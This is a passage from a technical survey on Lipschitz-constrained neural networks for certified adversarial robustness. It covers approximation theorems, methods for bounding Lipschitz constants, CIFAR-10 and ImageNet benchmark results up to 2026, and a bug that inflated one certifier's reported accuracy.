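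This works only if, at the new position of each sample, that sample's own linear function is the highest. Suppose a turn moves the samples from $(a x_i,b y_i)$ to $(a' x_i,b' y_i)$. With the constants that Goujon chose, the linear function of sample $i$ is higher than that of sample $j$ at this position by

$$\tfrac12\,(a-a')\,a'\,\bigl(\|x_i-x_j\|^2-\|y_i-y_j\|^2\bigr).$$

The factor in front is never negative because $a$ decreases from 1 to 0 over the turns. The bracket is never negative because $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, so the targets are no further apart than the inputs.

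**Halfspace projections.** A network still has to carry out the proximal map. The points on or above the graph of $\varphi$ form a region with flat sides, and projecting onto such a region (moving to its nearest point) can approximate the proximal map. The construction multiplies $\varphi$ by a small factor $\delta$ and starts from a depth of $1/\delta$ below the resulting graph. Projecting onto a surface of slope $\delta g$ then shifts the point sideways by about $\delta g\cdot\frac1\delta=g$, as required.

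The region is an intersection of halfspaces, each consisting of all points on one side of a flat boundary. A point can be projected onto one halfspace by rotating the space until the boundary is perpendicular to the last axis, clipping the last coordinate at the boundary, and rotating back. Repeatedly projecting onto each halfspace in turn leads to a point in the intersection, but not necessarily the one nearest the starting point. Goujon therefore mixes a small share $\alpha$ of the starting point back in after each round, a classical method that approaches the nearest point as $\alpha$ shrinks.

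Mixing two values requires two copies of the input, and copying is the step where the stacking argument failed in the Euclidean norm. Here the copies have weights $\sqrt\alpha$ and $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, whose squares add up to 1, so copying does not increase lengths. Adding the results with the same two weights gives an average of the two values with shares $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$.

**Conversion to ReLU.** The construction so far uses only two activations, one that cuts a number off at $\beta$ and one that leaves it unchanged. ReLU can do both on a bounded range:

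$$\min(t,\beta)=\beta-\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta-t),\qquad t=\mathrm{ReLU}(t+B)-B\quad\text{for } t\ge-B .$$

The shifts and changes of sign do not affect the norms of the weight matrices. The small errors from the individual steps add up, but no later layer amplifies them, since each is 1-Lipschitz.

The proof depends on rotations, which can increase a vector's maximum norm by a factor as large as the square root of the number of coordinates. It therefore does not apply to the maximum norm, where the earlier limits on ReLU networks still hold.

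### The 2018 claim in the Euclidean norm

Goujon's argument for finite samples applies directly to the images in the existence proof. If we drop the 5% of CIFAR-10 images that have a close neighbour in another class, the rest lie at least $2r=4.58$ from every image of another class. Each image gets ten target scores, $\sqrt2\,r$ for its own class and 0 for the others. The targets of two images from different classes are then exactly $2r$ apart, which is no further apart than the images. Some ReLU network with a layer-wise bound of 1 therefore produces scores as close to these targets as desired. Its margins are close to $\sqrt2\,r$, and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives certified radii close to $r=2.29$, the same as in the existence proof.

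So when network size is unrestricted, the layer-wise bound does not limit what networks can approximate in the Euclidean norm. The ten-class network above gets its certificates from the same bound that Huster and colleagues considered too restrictive. Their second step still holds for exact representation, for networks of limited size, and for the maximum norm. For the eleven alternating examples on a line, the layer-wise bound cannot certify a radius above 0.05 in the maximum norm, but in the Euclidean norm a large enough network can get as close as desired to the ideal radius of 0.5.

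The theorem also answers the question that Anil and colleagues left open. MaxMin networks can reproduce ReLU networks within the same Euclidean limits, so they are universal under those limits too, as are networks with the absolute value or learned splines. If network size is unlimited, none of these activations can approximate more functions than ReLU can. Any advantage they have under Euclidean limits must come from needing fewer layers or units, or from being easier to train.

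### Size and training

The networks in Goujon's proof may be enormous, and the theorem does not bound their width or depth. In the CIFAR-10 example, each turn uses one halfspace for each of about 47,500 training images, and each halfspace requires a layer. A hundred turns would need nearly five million layers even if one round of projections per turn were enough, and the proof does not bound the number of rounds. Much smaller networks may exist, since the proof is meant only to show that the approximation is possible.

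Lower limits on the required size are weak. The comparison of norms used earlier to correct the 2018 paper implies that a network with $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units can closely approximate a zigzag with $m$ bends only if $n^{h/2}\ge m+1$. For 99 bends, two hidden layers of 100 units satisfy this condition but may not be enough. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) studies the corresponding question for MaxMin networks. It starts from the fact that, without norm limits, ReLU networks of depth $\lceil\log_2(d+1)\rceil$ can represent every piecewise linear function of $d$ inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, that depth is 12, but the layers may have to be very wide.

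For any kind of network, the number of weights needed to approximate every Lipschitz function to a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the input dimension $d$, if each weight has a fixed number of bits. Consider a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, containing a grid of points 0.4 apart, three along each axis. Each point has a cone of slope 1 and height 0.2, pointing either up or down. The cones do not overlap, so every combination of directions gives a 1-Lipschitz function, and there are $2^{3^d}$ combinations. Any two combinations differ by 0.4 somewhere, so the network needs different weights to approximate each to within 0.1, and the weights must hold at least $3^d$ bits of information. With 32 bits per weight, that is about 1,800 weights for ten inputs and 109 million for twenty. Universality alone therefore does not guarantee that a network of practical size can represent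 a function that separates cats from trucks, although that function may be far simpler than the worst of these.

Universality does not make a good network easy to find. Anil and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing a Euclidean bound of 1 in three-layer networks. The looser one limits only the largest singular value of each weight matrix, and the stricter one sets all the singular values to 1. They trained both kinds of network to maximize the difference between the average output on real MNIST digits and the average output on artificial ones. With MaxMin, the difference was 1.36 under the looser limit and 2.16 under the stricter one. With ReLU, it was 0.95 and 1.40. The looser limit gave worse results with both activations, even though it permits every network that the stricter one permits and many more.

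## Numerical bounds: how far computed constants exceed the true ones

A designer can also compute the Lipschitz constant more accurately without changing the network. Several methods give smaller bounds than the product of the layers' norms, and for some simple functions the bounds are exact. These methods help less with a network trained in the usual way, because its output may change so fast with its input that even the true constant would certify only tiny radii. They help most when the network is trained to reduce the bound.

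### Which units can be on together

Once we know which ReLU units are on, a network with one hidden layer is linear, and its Lipschitz constant is the norm of a single matrix. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used this to bound the constant in the maximum norm:

$$L\;\le\;\max_{s\in\{0,1\}^n}\bigl\|W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_1\bigr\|_\infty .$$

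Here $s$ marks each of the $n$ hidden units as on (1) or off (0). Huster and colleagues call this the paired-layer bound because it treats the two weight matrices together.

In the network $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, one unit has slope 1 when on and the other has slope −1. The four patterns of on and off give slopes of 0, 1, −1 and 0, so the bound is 1, which is the true constant. The pattern with both units on never occurs, but including it doesn't raise the bound because the two slopes cancel.

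With 500 hidden units, as in the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues, there are $2^{500}$ patterns. Finding the best one amounts to choosing numbers equal to 1 or −1 to maximise a weighted sum of their products, which resembles the NP-hard problem MAXCUT. A semidefinite programme makes the problem tractable by replacing each number with a vector of length at most 1, and each product with the inner product of two vectors. The original choices are still allowed, so the maximum cannot fall and the bound stays valid. Grothendieck's inequality guarantees that the new maximum is less than 1.79 times the old one.

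Any larger overestimate must come from patterns that no input can produce. Huster and colleagues give an example with two units that cannot both be on. A function that fits their description is

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1),$$

which rises with slope 1 up to −1, stays flat until 1, and then rises with slope 1 again. Its true constant is 1. Both units contribute a slope of 1, so the pattern with both on gives a bound of 2. But one unit is on only above 1 and the other only below −1.

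No valid bound that depends only on the weights can be smaller than 2 for $g$. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has the same weights as $g$ but different added constants, and its slope between −1 and 1 is 2. A formula that ignores the added constants gives both networks the same bound, which must be at least 2 to hold for this second network.

The paired-layer bound is also loose for functions with many bends. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit changes the slope along a line once, by the size of its contribution. The positive contributions add up to at most the paired-layer bound, and so do the sizes of the negative ones, so the total change in slope is at most twice the bound. A zigzag with $m$ bends, whose slope alternates between $1$ and $-1$, has a total change of $2m$, so its paired-layer bound is at least $m$. This is half the layer-wise minimum for such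 a network, but with nine bends it is still nine times the true constant.

### Semidefinite bounds for deeper networks

LipSDP (2019) extends semidefinite bounds to networks of any depth in the Euclidean norm. It uses the fact that if a ReLU unit's input changes by $v$, its output changes by an amount $a$ that has the same sign and is no larger in magnitude, so $a(v-a)\ge 0$. LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a non-negative number, adds them up, and searches for the multipliers that prove the smallest Lipschitz constant.

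For $|x|$, suppose the input changes by $d$ and the outputs of the two units change by $a_1$ and $a_2$. Then $a_1(d-a_1)\ge0$ and $a_2(-d-a_2)\ge0$. With a multiplier of 2 for each unit,

$$d^2-(a_1+a_2)^2 \;=\; 2a_1(d-a_1)+2a_2(-d-a_2)+(d-a_1+a_2)^2 .$$

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than $d$, and the constant is 1. In a larger network, the remainder is a quadratic expression in many variables. Showing that it is never negative means showing that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, a condition that semidefinite programmes can handle.

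Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that one choice of LipSDP's multipliers reproduces the layer-wise bound, so the best choice never gives a looser bound. The layer-wise bound is loose because it would hold for any activation that does not stretch distances. LipSDP also uses the fact that ReLU never decreases.

According to ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, the computation needed to enforce this condition during training grows with the cube of the number of units, so doubling the units takes about eight times as much. They also note that the version of LipSDP with one multiplier per unit avoids counterexamples that other researchers found to a more elaborate version.

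Several faster methods lose some accuracy. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) splits the large matrix condition into one small condition per layer. The split is exact, but the algorithm chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, looking only one layer ahead, so it can miss the best combination. A variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the remaining small optimisation problems with a formula. On deep networks, the methods were up to several thousand times faster than earlier ones.

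Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, avoid semidefinite programmes altogether. Their method, LipLT, splits ReLU into a linear part and a remainder, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\frac12t+\frac12|t|$. For one hidden layer this gives

$$L\;\le\;\tfrac12\|W_2W_1\|+\tfrac12\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\| .$$

The first term is at most half the layer-wise bound, and the second is exactly half, so LipLT can at best halve that bound for such a network. It halves the bound for $|x|$ because $W_2W_1=0$.

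Applying all these formulas to the two small networks gives the following bounds.

| Method | $\lvert x\rvert$ | $g(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 1 |
| Layer-wise bound | 2 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 2 |
| LipLT | 1 | 2 |
| Paired-layer bound | 1 | 2 |
| LipSDP | 1 | 2 |

Syed and Hu improve ECLipsE-Fast by scaling its multipliers by a factor $c$ between 0 and 2. For $|x|$, the resulting bound is $\sqrt{2/c}$, which falls from 1.41 at $c=1$ toward 1 as $c$ approaches 2. The best factor depends on the network. Setting $c=1.3$ lowered the bounds for networks trained on MNIST but raised them for large random networks.

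In September 2026, more accurate bounds still required more computation. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks in control systems. Full semidefinite conditions grow with the total number of units, while a single Lipschitz bound takes little computation but discards information about how the network interacts with the rest of the system. As a compromise, the paper uses a condition whose size depends only on the widths of the last two layers.

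### Bounds that hold near one input

A bound can be smaller if it only has to hold near one input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes Euclidean bounds that hold within a ball around a chosen input. It works through the network layer by layer and bounds how much each unit's input can vary within the ball. A unit whose input stays positive has a slope of exactly 1, one whose input stays negative has a slope of exactly 0, and only the remaining units can have either slope.

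Unlike the global methods, this calculation takes the added constants into account. At $x=3$, the function $g$ has a score of 2. With the global bound of 2, the certified radius for the score's sign is 1. Between 1 and 5, one unit of $g$ stays on and the other stays off, so the local constant is 1 and the certified radius is 2, which is exactly the distance at which the score reaches zero.

A local bound holds only inside its ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius and the radius that the margin and the local constant allow. In a tiny ball, Xu and Sivaranjani's bounds came close to the exact slope at the centre, but the certified radius cannot exceed the ball's. In a larger ball more units can switch, so the bound rises.

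A local bound also has to be recomputed for every input, whereas a global bound is computed once per network. Fazlyab and colleagues question whether local Lipschitz bounds have any advantage over other local certificates, which can be more accurate with a similar amount of computation. For training, they prefer global bounds that are tighter than the layer-wise product.

### Measured gaps on trained networks

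Nobody can compute the true constant of a large network, but an attack gives a lower limit on its worst-case error and a certificate gives an upper limit. Raghunathan and colleagues measured both limits on MNIST, with 500 hidden units and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They compared their semidefinite bound with a method by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong that solves linear programmes for each image. A separate network had been trained against each bound.

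| Bound used in training | Error under attack | Semidefinite bound on error | Linear-programming bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear programming | 22% | 93% | 26% |

The true worst-case error of the network trained with linear programming lies between 22% and 26%, so the semidefinite bound of 93% is at least 67 percentage points too high. On the network trained with the semidefinite method, the linear-programming bound is at least 64 points too high. Both networks are fairly robust, but each method works well only on the network trained with it and gives an almost uninformative bound for the other.

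Raghunathan and colleagues also tested networks trained in other ways. On all five networks compared, the semidefinite bound was tighter than a bound based on the product of the layers' Euclidean norms. But on a network trained against simulated attacks, the semidefinite bound remained far above the error that an attack could cause. For networks not trained with the method, each semidefinite programme took about ten minutes to solve, so the 45 programmes, one for each pair of digits, took about eight hours per network.

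More recent studies mostly compare upper bounds with each other. Syed and Hu computed Euclidean bounds for three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 units per layer. ECLipsE-Fast gave bounds of 18.8 to 19.9, and the best of their own formulas gave bounds 3% to 8% lower. With the smallest of the new bounds, 17.3, certifying the common MNIST radius of 1.58 would require a margin of about 39. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, the bound fell by 9%, from 74.6 to 67.6. Their tables include neither the layer-wise product nor a lower bound on the true constant, so they don't show how far the bounds exceed it.

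In the most direct measurement to date, by Tsuzuku and colleagues, training against the layer-wise bound cut its looseness from a factor of about 40 to 1.42. Training narrowed the gap far more than the improved formulas of 2025 did on MNIST, but those formulas started from a bound that was already tighter than the layer-wise one.

### Why training has to use the bound

Calculating a bound more accurately does not change the network's function, and no valid method can certify a radius larger than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Raghunathan and colleagues saw this limit in a network trained with a penalty on the squared weights. Their bound was relatively tight on this network, but the certificate was weak because the network itself was vulnerable to attacks, which caused many errors.

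Training a network against a bound changes the function it computes as well as the bound. Raghunathan and colleagues explain why an upper bound on the worst-case error is a safer training target than the error under a simulated attack, which is a lower bound. A loose upper bound overestimates the worst-case error, so training tends to move away from weights where the bound is loose. Training against a simulated attack may instead settle on weights that only seem robust, because the attack underestimates the worst-case error there.

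Solving a semidefinite programme after every update would be too slow. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore used the dual problem, which gives a valid bound for any values of its variables. Training can optimise these variables together with the network's weights, and each step requires only the largest eigenvalues of some matrices. After training, the bound was almost as tight as one from solving the programmes exactly.

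Calculating a tighter bound after training can still help, but only if the network is already robust. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents a tighter relaxation for arbitrary ReLU networks. The relaxation gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained against it.

When training limits the computed bound, a tighter method of computing it also permits more functions. For example, two ReLU units can compute $|x|$ exactly under a LipSDP limit of 1. Given Goujon's theorem, the advantage in the Euclidean norm is mainly that smaller networks suffice. In the maximum norm, a tighter bound permits functions that networks under the layer-wise limit cannot even approximate.

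Simplifying a tighter bound so that it is fast enough for training can undo the improvement. ul Abdeen and colleagues show that if the LipSDP condition is split into completely independent conditions for each layer, the best value for a layer is the square of its largest singular value. Combining these values gives the layer-wise bound again. LipSDP is tighter because it links the layers, but linking them also takes a lot of computation.

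### Corners that a piecewise linear score cannot follow

Even an exact Lipschitz constant would leave some robust points uncertified. Leino found that this happens because the points at a fixed Euclidean distance around a corner of the decision boundary form a curve, while the level sets of a piecewise linear score have flat sides. The argument applies to both ReLU and MaxMin networks, since both have piecewise linear scores.

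Leino calls a certification method complete for a family of networks if, for every decision boundary the family can produce, the method certifies all the robust points of at least one network in the family with that boundary. Lipschitz certification is complete for the family of all Lipschitz functions, but not for piecewise linear networks.

This result depends on the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, the points within a given distance of an input form a cube, so the surface at a fixed distance from a piecewise linear boundary also has flat pieces, and the mismatch disappears. The definition is also strict, since it requires an exact certificate at every robust point, including points far from any data.

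The approximation theorems remove the obstacle if a small error is acceptable. On a bounded region, a large enough ReLU or MaxMin network with a Euclidean layer-wise bound of 1 can stay within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the signed distance to the boundary. It can therefore certify every point there for a radius of its true distance minus $\varepsilon$. Leino accepts that networks can approximate curves this way, but argues that the real drawback is the extra capacity they need.

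Leino measured this effect on a two-dimensional boundary with one right-angled corner, $\max(x_1,x_2)=0$, which a MaxMin network with two hidden units can compute. The data curved around the corner at exactly the distance to be certified. Trained networks with 2 and 20 hidden units left some points uncertified, while one with 200 units certified nearly all of them. The smaller networks also blunted the corner. The limitation can therefore look like underfitting, which Huster and colleagues reported in 2018.

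A single corner does not need that many units. Consider the function

$$\max_j\,(x_1\cos\theta_j+x_2\sin\theta_j),$$

with angles $\theta_j$ spaced evenly from 0 to 90 degrees. It has the same boundary and a Lipschitz constant of 1. With two angles, it is the original function and certifies at least 71% of the true distance at every point. With five angles, it certifies at least 98%. The experiment left no room for even a 2% shortfall, which may be part of the reason why the trained networks needed so many units.

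A piecewise linear score needs far more pieces around a corner in many dimensions, but not necessarily far more units. If 100 flat faces meet at right angles, comparing areas on a sphere shows that the score needs at least about 800,000 pieces to certify 90% of the true distance everywhere around the corner. A deep network can produce these pieces with only 891 linear functions by combining two values at a time. Its seven levels contain 99 copies of the function above, with nine angles each, and certify at least 96% of the distance. The network's true constant is 1, but its layer-wise bound is much larger, so the construction depends on Leino's assumption that the exact constant is available.

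Imperfect certificates can also pass current benchmarks. Around a right-angled corner with $d$ faces, a score that follows the faces certifies at least $1/\sqrt d$ of the true distance. A CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 2.29, which the existence proof allows, would therefore pass the usual Euclidean benchmark even opposite a corner with 250 faces.

Leino also raises the concern that certified accuracy can drop more than ordinary accuracy between training and test data. Training rewards a network for rounding off its score only around corners close to training examples. Near a test image at another corner, the network may be just as robust but unable to certify it.

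## Benchmark results: certified accuracy from 2018 to 2026

Between 2021 and January 2026, the certified robust accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 rose from 61.4% to 73.2% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, without extra training images. Most of these networks still use the layer-wise bound that Huster and colleagues considered too restrictive, but with layers for which the bound is nearly exact. Network size, architecture, loss and training algorithm all changed over the same period, so the rise does not show that earlier networks could represent too few functions. In the few experiments that change only one part, changing the activation or layer type usually makes a difference of at most a few percentage points.

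### Layers that preserve length

The layer-wise bound is loose when successive layers each stretch a different direction most. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so every vector keeps its Euclidean length. MaxMin and the absolute value also preserve the size of small changes almost everywhere. In a network built only from such parts, a small change keeps its size through every layer, so the layer-wise bound of 1 is exact. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs, such as the last layer of a classifier, must shrink some changes.

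Ordinary gradient descent would soon make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, avoid this by training an unrestricted square matrix $B$ and computing the layer's weights from it:

$$A=B-B^{\!\top},\qquad Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

Because $A^{\!\top}=-A$, the vector $Av$ is at right angles to $v$ for every $v$. By Pythagoras' theorem, $v+Av$ and $v-Av$ therefore have the same length. The matrix $Q$ maps the first to the second, so it preserves length. The inverse always exists, since $v+Av$ is at least as long as $v$. For example,

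$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

a rotation by 53 degrees. No choice of $A$ gives a half-turn, so the Cayley transform leaves out some orthogonal matrices. Trockman and Kolter tried to recover some of them by multiplying $Q$ by fixed random signs, but their results did not improve.

Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position. Trockman and Kolter make these layers orthogonal by taking a Fourier transform, which turns each layer into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency, and applying the Cayley transform to each matrix. Making only the filter orthogonal would not make the whole layer orthogonal. In their tests, the layers changed the length of random inputs by less than one part in 100,000. They also estimated a trained network's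 local Lipschitz constant at 0.74 by searching near individual images for the steepest slopes. The network's bound was 1, so a tighter bound could have enlarged its certificates by at most about a third.

### Losses that reward a margin

An orthogonal network can classify images correctly with margins close to zero, and its certificates are then useless. Trockman and Kolter therefore trained with a hinge loss, which for a margin $M$ is

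$$\max\bigl(0,\;\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon_0-M\bigr).$$

The loss is zero once the certified radius reaches $\varepsilon_0$, which is set to 0.5, more than three times the benchmark radius of 36/255 (0.141). A larger $\varepsilon_0$ gives stronger certificates but lower accuracy.

In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced GloRo, which adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$. The predicted class beats the artificial one only if the prediction has a certified radius above $\varepsilon$, so training for accuracy also trains for certification. According to Brau and colleagues, a later loss called EMMA makes the required lead depend on which class is currently the runner-up.

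Like the high-temperature loss of Béthune and colleagues, some newer losses put less weight on examples that already have a large margin. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* multiplies the loss on each example by $(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the correct class after that class's score is reduced. With $\beta=2$, the factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.01 at $p=0.9$.

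### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The benchmark radius of 36/255 goes back to a 2018 paper by Wong and colleagues on another kind of certificate. The table shows some of the results that *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compiles for networks trained on the original images. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
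|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| LOT, 2022 | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| AOL, 2022 | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| SLL, 2023 | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet, 2024 | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

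From the first row to the last, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 11.8 points and clean accuracy by 10.4. Much of the progress at this radius therefore seems to come from classifying more images correctly. Among correctly classified images, the share with a certificate rose only from 82% to 86%.

The ranking differs at a radius of 108/255, where the 2022 AOL network still has the highest certified accuracy despite its low clean accuracy. Even this radius (0.42) is small compared with the 2.29 that the existence proof shows is possible for 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues described no Lipschitz network for image classification newer than LipNeXt.

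### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt trains its orthogonal matrices directly instead of computing them from unrestricted ones. Each update multiplies a matrix $X$ by the exponential of a matrix $\Delta$ with $\Delta^{\!\top}=-\Delta$. This exponential is always orthogonal, so the product is too. Since $\Delta$ is usually tiny, Hu and colleagues approximate the exponential with the first few terms of its series. They use the shortest approximation, $I+\Delta+\frac12\Delta^2$, only when the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$ is below 0.05, where it lengthens a vector by at most two parts in ten million. To keep these errors from building up, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

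The network also has no convolutions. In each layer, a quarter of the channels (the numbers stored for each position) move by one position up, down, left or right, and orthogonal matrices mix the channels. Hu and colleagues justify this design with a theorem that a filter that acts on a single channel and wraps around at the edges preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can shift the image and change its sign, but it cannot blur or detect edges within one channel.

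The theorem is false for filters as wide as the image. On a row of three pixels, a filter with entries $\frac23,\frac23,-\frac13$ preserves length. The proof mistakenly treats an inequality as an equality.

However, the theorem is true for the small filters used in practice. Suppose a filter on a long row of pixels has several non-zero entries, the outermost $D$ pixels apart. Two images that each have one bright pixel, with those pixels $D$ apart, are at right angles as vectors. After filtering, they overlap in exactly one pixel, so they are no longer at right angles. A linear map that preserves length also preserves right angles, so this filter cannot preserve length.

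### Larger networks and ImageNet

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters classified 57.0% of test images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, the best earlier network trained on the original images, had 49.3% clean and 37.6% certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model of the same size for a radius of 1. It had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet.

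They also varied the network's width and depth on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, again at a radius of 1. Each step down the table roughly doubles the number of parameters.

| Width (32 layers) | Clean | Certified | Depth (width 2,048) | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
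| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each increase in width added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off at a billion parameters. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers. With the total fixed at a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best, but certified accuracy was only 1.4 points lower with 8 very wide layers.

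In 2018, Huster and colleagues had found that larger networks barely improved their certificates. The steady gains from width fit Goujon's theorem, which guarantees a good approximation only if the network is large enough. But larger networks are often easier to train too, so these results don't distinguish between the two explanations. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at radius 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Even larger networks lost certified accuracy while clean accuracy kept rising, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting.

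### Changing one part at a time

Changing only the activation or the layer gives better evidence about representation than comparing complete networks. Hu and colleagues tested four activations in the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt.

| Activation | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| Absolute value on half of the channels | 84.6% | 72.9% |
| Absolute value on three quarters of the channels | 85.0% | 73.2% |
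| Absolute value on all channels | 84.3% | 72.5% |

The four activations differ by at most 0.7 points. They are equally expressive on bounded inputs under Euclidean norm constraints, so the differences may not come from what the networks can represent.

The comparison does not include ReLU, the activation the 2018 argument was about. Trockman and Kolter say that MaxMin worked better than ReLU in their networks but give no figures.

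They do report results for different layers in an otherwise identical network. At a radius of 36/255, Cayley layers certified 59.2% of CIFAR-10 images and an earlier orthogonal design called BCOP certified 58.3%. Spectral normalisation, which divides a convolution by its largest singular value without controlling the others, certified 55.7%. It permits every orthogonal convolution with filters of the same size and many non-orthogonal ones, so its lower result suggests a problem with training. The digit experiments of Anil and colleagues suggested the same, since a looser limit on the weights also did worse there.

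Lowering the Cayley network's Lipschitz bound from 1 to 0.85 raised its certified accuracy to 60.0% and lowered its clean accuracy by one point. Rescaling alone would not have changed the certificates, so the lower bound must have affected the result through training. The gain in certified accuracy was about as large as the difference between the two orthogonal designs.

BRONet provides similar evidence. Its layers use matrices of the form $I-2V(V^{\!\top}V)^{-1}V^{\!\top}$, which are reflections and make up only some of the orthogonal matrices. In the widest version of a standard CIFAR-100 network, these layers reached 36.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, compared with 36.1% for LOT and 35.5% for SOC, two less restricted designs. The same paper reports ImageNet results for successive changes to LiResNet. The new loss raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%, a different pooling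 step raised it to 37.1%, and the new layers raised it to 37.6%.

Removing the shifts from LipNeXt had a far larger effect. The network could then no longer combine neighbouring positions within its layers, and certified accuracy fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. This limit on what the network can represent comes from its architecture, not from the Lipschitz bound. The same limit may explain a result in Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), where a fully connected ReLU network certified only 36.0% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* suggests that such networks may lack the capacity for the task. However, the networks it used for comparison also had convolutions and extra training images, so ReLU may not be the cause.

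There is less evidence on bounds tighter than the layer-wise product. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, build residual networks that satisfy a LipSDP-style condition on several layers at once. They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL layers on 121 small tabular datasets. Their networks also have more layers per residual block, so the tighter bound may not be the only cause of the gains.

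### Randomized smoothing at the same radii

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for the Euclidean norm. If the noise in smoothing has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two leading classes receive shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the votes, the certified radius is

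$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. In Lipschitz terms, as Brau and colleagues show, the transformed shares $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ have a constant of $1/\sigma$.

In 2021, Trockman and Kolter wrote that no deterministic method yet performed as well as smoothing. Hu and colleagues chose a radius of 1 for ImageNet because research on smoothing often uses it. But they give no accuracies for smoothing, so their 22.4% does not show which approach now certifies more. They also say that smoothing takes so much computing that most researchers test it on at most 1,000 images.

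### Certificates that were wrong

All these figures assume that the program computing the certificates is correct. GloRo's reference program wrongly reported 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues produced this result by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubling those in the next, which changes neither the function nor the layer-wise bound. They found successful attacks within the certified radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

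The error was in the program's version of the power method, which estimates the largest singular value of a matrix $W$ by repeatedly replacing a vector $v$ with $W^{\!\top}Wv$, rescaled to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added $10^{-9}$ to the length before dividing. When the weights are very small, the true length is below $10^{-9}$, so the vector shrinks in every round and the estimate shrinks with it.

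Even a correctly implemented power method underestimates a matrix's largest singular value. For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, and a starting vector with equal components in the two corresponding directions, the first estimate is 0.951 and the estimate after five rounds is 0.990. If every layer of a ten-layer network has the five-round error, the certified radii are about 11% too large.

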